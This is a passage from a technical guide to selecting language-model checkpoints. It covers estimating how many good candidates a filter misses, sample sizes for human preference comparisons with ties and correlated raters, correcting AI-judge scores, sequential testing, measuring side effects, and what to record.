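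The same calculation works for checkpoints. If raters find $G$ good candidates on the shortlists and $g$ among $a$ audited rejects, and the filter rejected $R$ in all, the share of good candidates it caught is about

$$\frac{G}{G+R\,g/a}$$

Suppose that over 20 selections the shortlists contained 24 candidates better than their baselines. The filter rejected 200 others, and 4 of the 40 audited were also better, which suggests that about 20 of the 200 were. The filter therefore kept about 24 of 44 good candidates, or 55 percent. Counting only the 4 found in the audit would have given 86 percent.

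An estimate based on four misses is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 34 to 81 percent. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed case instead of two would have raised the estimated detection rate from 77 to 87 percent. Finding no misses in a small audit is also weak evidence. If two audited rejects are both worse than the baseline, up to 78 percent of the rejects could still be better than it. After 20 such results, the limit falls to 14 percent.

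Pooling audits also assumes that the filter works about equally well each time. Chang and colleagues found that choosing a checkpoint by accuracy did better on average than taking the final one in 9 of 19 math setups and worse in the other 10, so a filter that has worked well on one training recipe may not work well on the next.

### How many comparisons people must make

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) gives the standard formula for telling a win rate from 50 percent:

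$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the win rate's distance from 50 percent. The two $z$ values are 1.96 for a significance level of 5 percent and 0.84 for a power of 80 percent, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Checkpoint 6 wins 55 percent of the time, so detecting its difference from 50 percent takes $2.80^2/0.01=784$ comparisons, or 1,051 at 90 percent power. Large differences take far fewer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) calculates that about 114 observations are enough to tell 65 percent from 50 at 90 percent power.

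Comparing three shortlisted candidates with the baseline therefore takes about 2,350 comparisons. Three tests give three chances of a false alarm, and correcting for this by dividing the significance level by three raises the total to about 3,140. For the same total, the developer can instead use the first 2,350 comparisons only to choose a candidate and then test that candidate once on 784 new prompts. The result of this final test is free of the winner's curse. Software such as *evalci* (2026) automates less wasteful corrections, including Holm's, which applies the strictest threshold only to the strongest result.

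The audit can be smaller because it is meant to catch large mistakes. Detecting a rejected candidate that wins 60 percent of the time takes 196 comparisons, so two audits add about an eighth to the total. An audit of this size has only a 29 percent chance of a significant result for a rejected candidate that wins 55 percent of the time.

Ties raise these numbers because the formula counts only comparisons with a winner. In Lee's analysis of Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 21.1 percent among pairs with win rates within 10 points of 50 percent. At that rate, getting 784 comparisons with a winner takes about 990 comparisons in total. In HelpSteer3's final check, nearly half the verdicts were ties, and at that rate it would take 1,500.

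Several verdicts on the same prompt give less information than the same number on different prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to adjust for such clusters. If $m$ raters judge each prompt and their verdicts have a correlation of $c$, the number of verdicts needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)c$. With three raters and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6. Adjusting for a tie rate of 21.1 percent as well raises the number needed from 3,140 comparisons to about 6,370, or roughly 320 hours at three minutes each.

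Raters also carry habits from one prompt to the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated model comparisons in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using real ratings of toxic comments. The same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept each batch's raters together, reaching statistical significance took between two and five times as many ratings, depending on the measure. The factor could be quite different for comparing chatbot answers.

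Even a weak influence on every verdict, such as an ambiguous instruction, can leave a test with too few comparisons. Lee's formula for correlated judgments implies that if every pair of verdicts had a correlation of 0.001, the number of comparisons needed would rise from 784 to about 3,600. At 0.0013, no number would be enough. Lee found almost no effect of correlation in the Arena data, but he checked only for correlation within prompts, and nearly every prompt appeared only once. Using more raters, each giving fewer verdicts, would reduce the risk from raters' personal habits but not from a bad instruction.

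Lee suggests estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive comparisons. A pilot of that size can show that a large difference exists, but its estimate is a poor basis for planning. In his example, a win rate of 56 percent in 50 comparisons leads to a planned total of 731, but the margin of error on that win rate is about 14 points. Planning for the smallest difference that matters, as written down in step 1, avoids relying on the pilot estimate.

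When comparing a larger number of systems, simulation is more practical than a formula. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated studies of 24 systems to see how often they would recover the right ranking. Simulated studies with 80 participants making 30 comparisons each reached the target of 90 percent, and the real study used 106 participants.

### Cheaper comparisons

A developer who uses an AI judge can get by with fewer human verdicts, but still needs some. The judge scores every prompt, people score a random sample, and the developer uses their scores to correct the judge's average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests corrections of this kind with human verdicts on 10 percent of the comparisons.

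The share of human verdicts that an AI judge can replace depends on how well it predicts them. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 if the two models being compared are evenly matched. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, the best simple correction would replace a share of the human ones equal to the square of that correlation, or about 13 percent. At 85 percent agreement, it would replace about half.

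Stopping early avoids more data collection when the difference between models is large, but repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test produces too many false positives. A developer who checks ten times as the data come in, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will find a difference between identical models about 19 percent of the time.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) combines an AI judge with a test that can be stopped at any time. The method, SOLD, decides whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within a chosen tolerance. It keeps a running score for each possibility, starting at 1. Each human label multiplies the score by a factor that averages no more than 1 if that possibility is false. A score that reaches 40 is therefore strong evidence for that possibility, and the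 chance of a wrong decision stays below 5 percent no matter when labeling stops.

The AI judge also helps choose which prompts people label. Skipping prompts on which the judge is confident can slow the test down. Suppose the judge is almost certain that only the new model is right on some prompt, and the software selects that prompt a tenth as often as it would at random. To keep the estimate unbiased, any correction from that prompt is multiplied by ten. If only the old model is right, the outcome is about 2 below the prediction, so the correction is about −20 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. The test has to allow for a correction that large, so it takes longer even if none occurs.

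SOLD therefore labels each prompt at least in proportion to how far the judge could have overestimated the outcome. It needed fewer labels than every other method in simulations and on two question-answering datasets. The same scoring would also work for human preferences with ties, but the experiments scored answers only as right or wrong.

### Looking for silent effects

A candidate can win the human comparison and still lack a behavior that none of the prompts called for. To check for this, the developer gives the kept and rejected candidates the same prompts and measures what they do. Answer length and refusals of harmless requests are easy to measure automatically. Hedging should be measured on prompts with clear answers, where every "it depends" is unnecessary. Sorting a hundred wrong answers from each candidate by type can show that one makes arithmetic mistakes while another invents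 sources. Measuring variety requires several answers per prompt. Measuring rare wanted behaviors requires prompts designed to elicit them and enough samples to catch something that happens once in a hundred tries.

The most informative comparison is between the kept candidate and the average of all the candidates except the clear failures, because it shows how selection changed the model's behavior. The report should also include the baseline. Because an overall average can hide a loss in one area, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports separate scores for following instructions and answering questions.

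Detecting a small change takes many samples. For example, detecting a rise in needless refusals from 3 to 5 percent takes about 1,500 answers from each of two models. With 20 traits in the profile, one will probably appear to differ by chance, so a surprising difference needs a second test on new prompts. The report should give every difference with its margin of error, including those that aren't significant.

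The profile can also explain a suspiciously high score. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses features such as length and formatting to model how each AI judge departs from human preferences. If the selected candidate differs from the others mainly in those features, its score may be mostly due to the judge's bias.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Next action |
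|---|---|
| A randomly chosen reject beats the whole shortlist | Send raters the other rejects, and stop using that filter for this recipe |
| The winner's lead disappears on new prompts | Keep the final checkpoint |
| Raters call most pairs a tie | Stop comparing, and choose by variety or cost |
| The AI judge and the raters rank the shortlist differently | Follow the raters, and read the prompts on which they disagree with the judge |
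| The score rises with answer length | Repeat the comparison with pairs of similar length |
| Many answers repeat themselves or hit the length limit | Discard the candidate, however close it is to the teacher |
| A wanted behavior appears only in rejected candidates | Collect answers for human feedback from one of them as well |
| Every candidate has the same fault | Change the training data, because choosing again won't help |

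### What to record

Suppose a developer reports that the chosen checkpoint won 54 percent of 784 comparisons with the baseline. If it was the only candidate that raters compared, the result is statistically significant. If it was the best of 30, the result is almost no evidence of improvement, because even if all 30 were only as good as the baseline, the luckiest would win about 53.6 percent. An outsider can't tell which case applies without knowing the number of candidates, so the record should begin with that number, counting abandoned runs, extra seeds and merges.

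It should then state the selection rule as it stood before anyone saw the scores, with the date and any later changes. An outsider also needs to know who or what wrote the reference answers, how many there are, and whether the same teacher or judge was also used in training. The scores of rejected candidates matter as much as the winner's, because they show how much the candidates differed and whether the winner's lead was larger than the noise.

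For the human comparison, the record should include the instructions, the number of raters, every verdict including ties, and how many times the developer checked the results before stopping. It helps if the comparison includes some items with known answers. DeepMind's annotators reached nearly 90 percent accuracy on such items when they judged recorded scenes. The record should also describe how the developer drew the audited rejects and how those rejects performed.

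Chang and colleagues set a good example by releasing their predictions, scores, plans for dividing the data, checkpoint choices and code, so others can apply a different selection rule to the same candidates. A company that can't release its prompts could still publish a table of scores for numbered checkpoints.

The developer should also keep the rejected weights at least until the raters have finished, since an audit is of little use if the better checkpoint has been deleted. Thirty copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 480 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.
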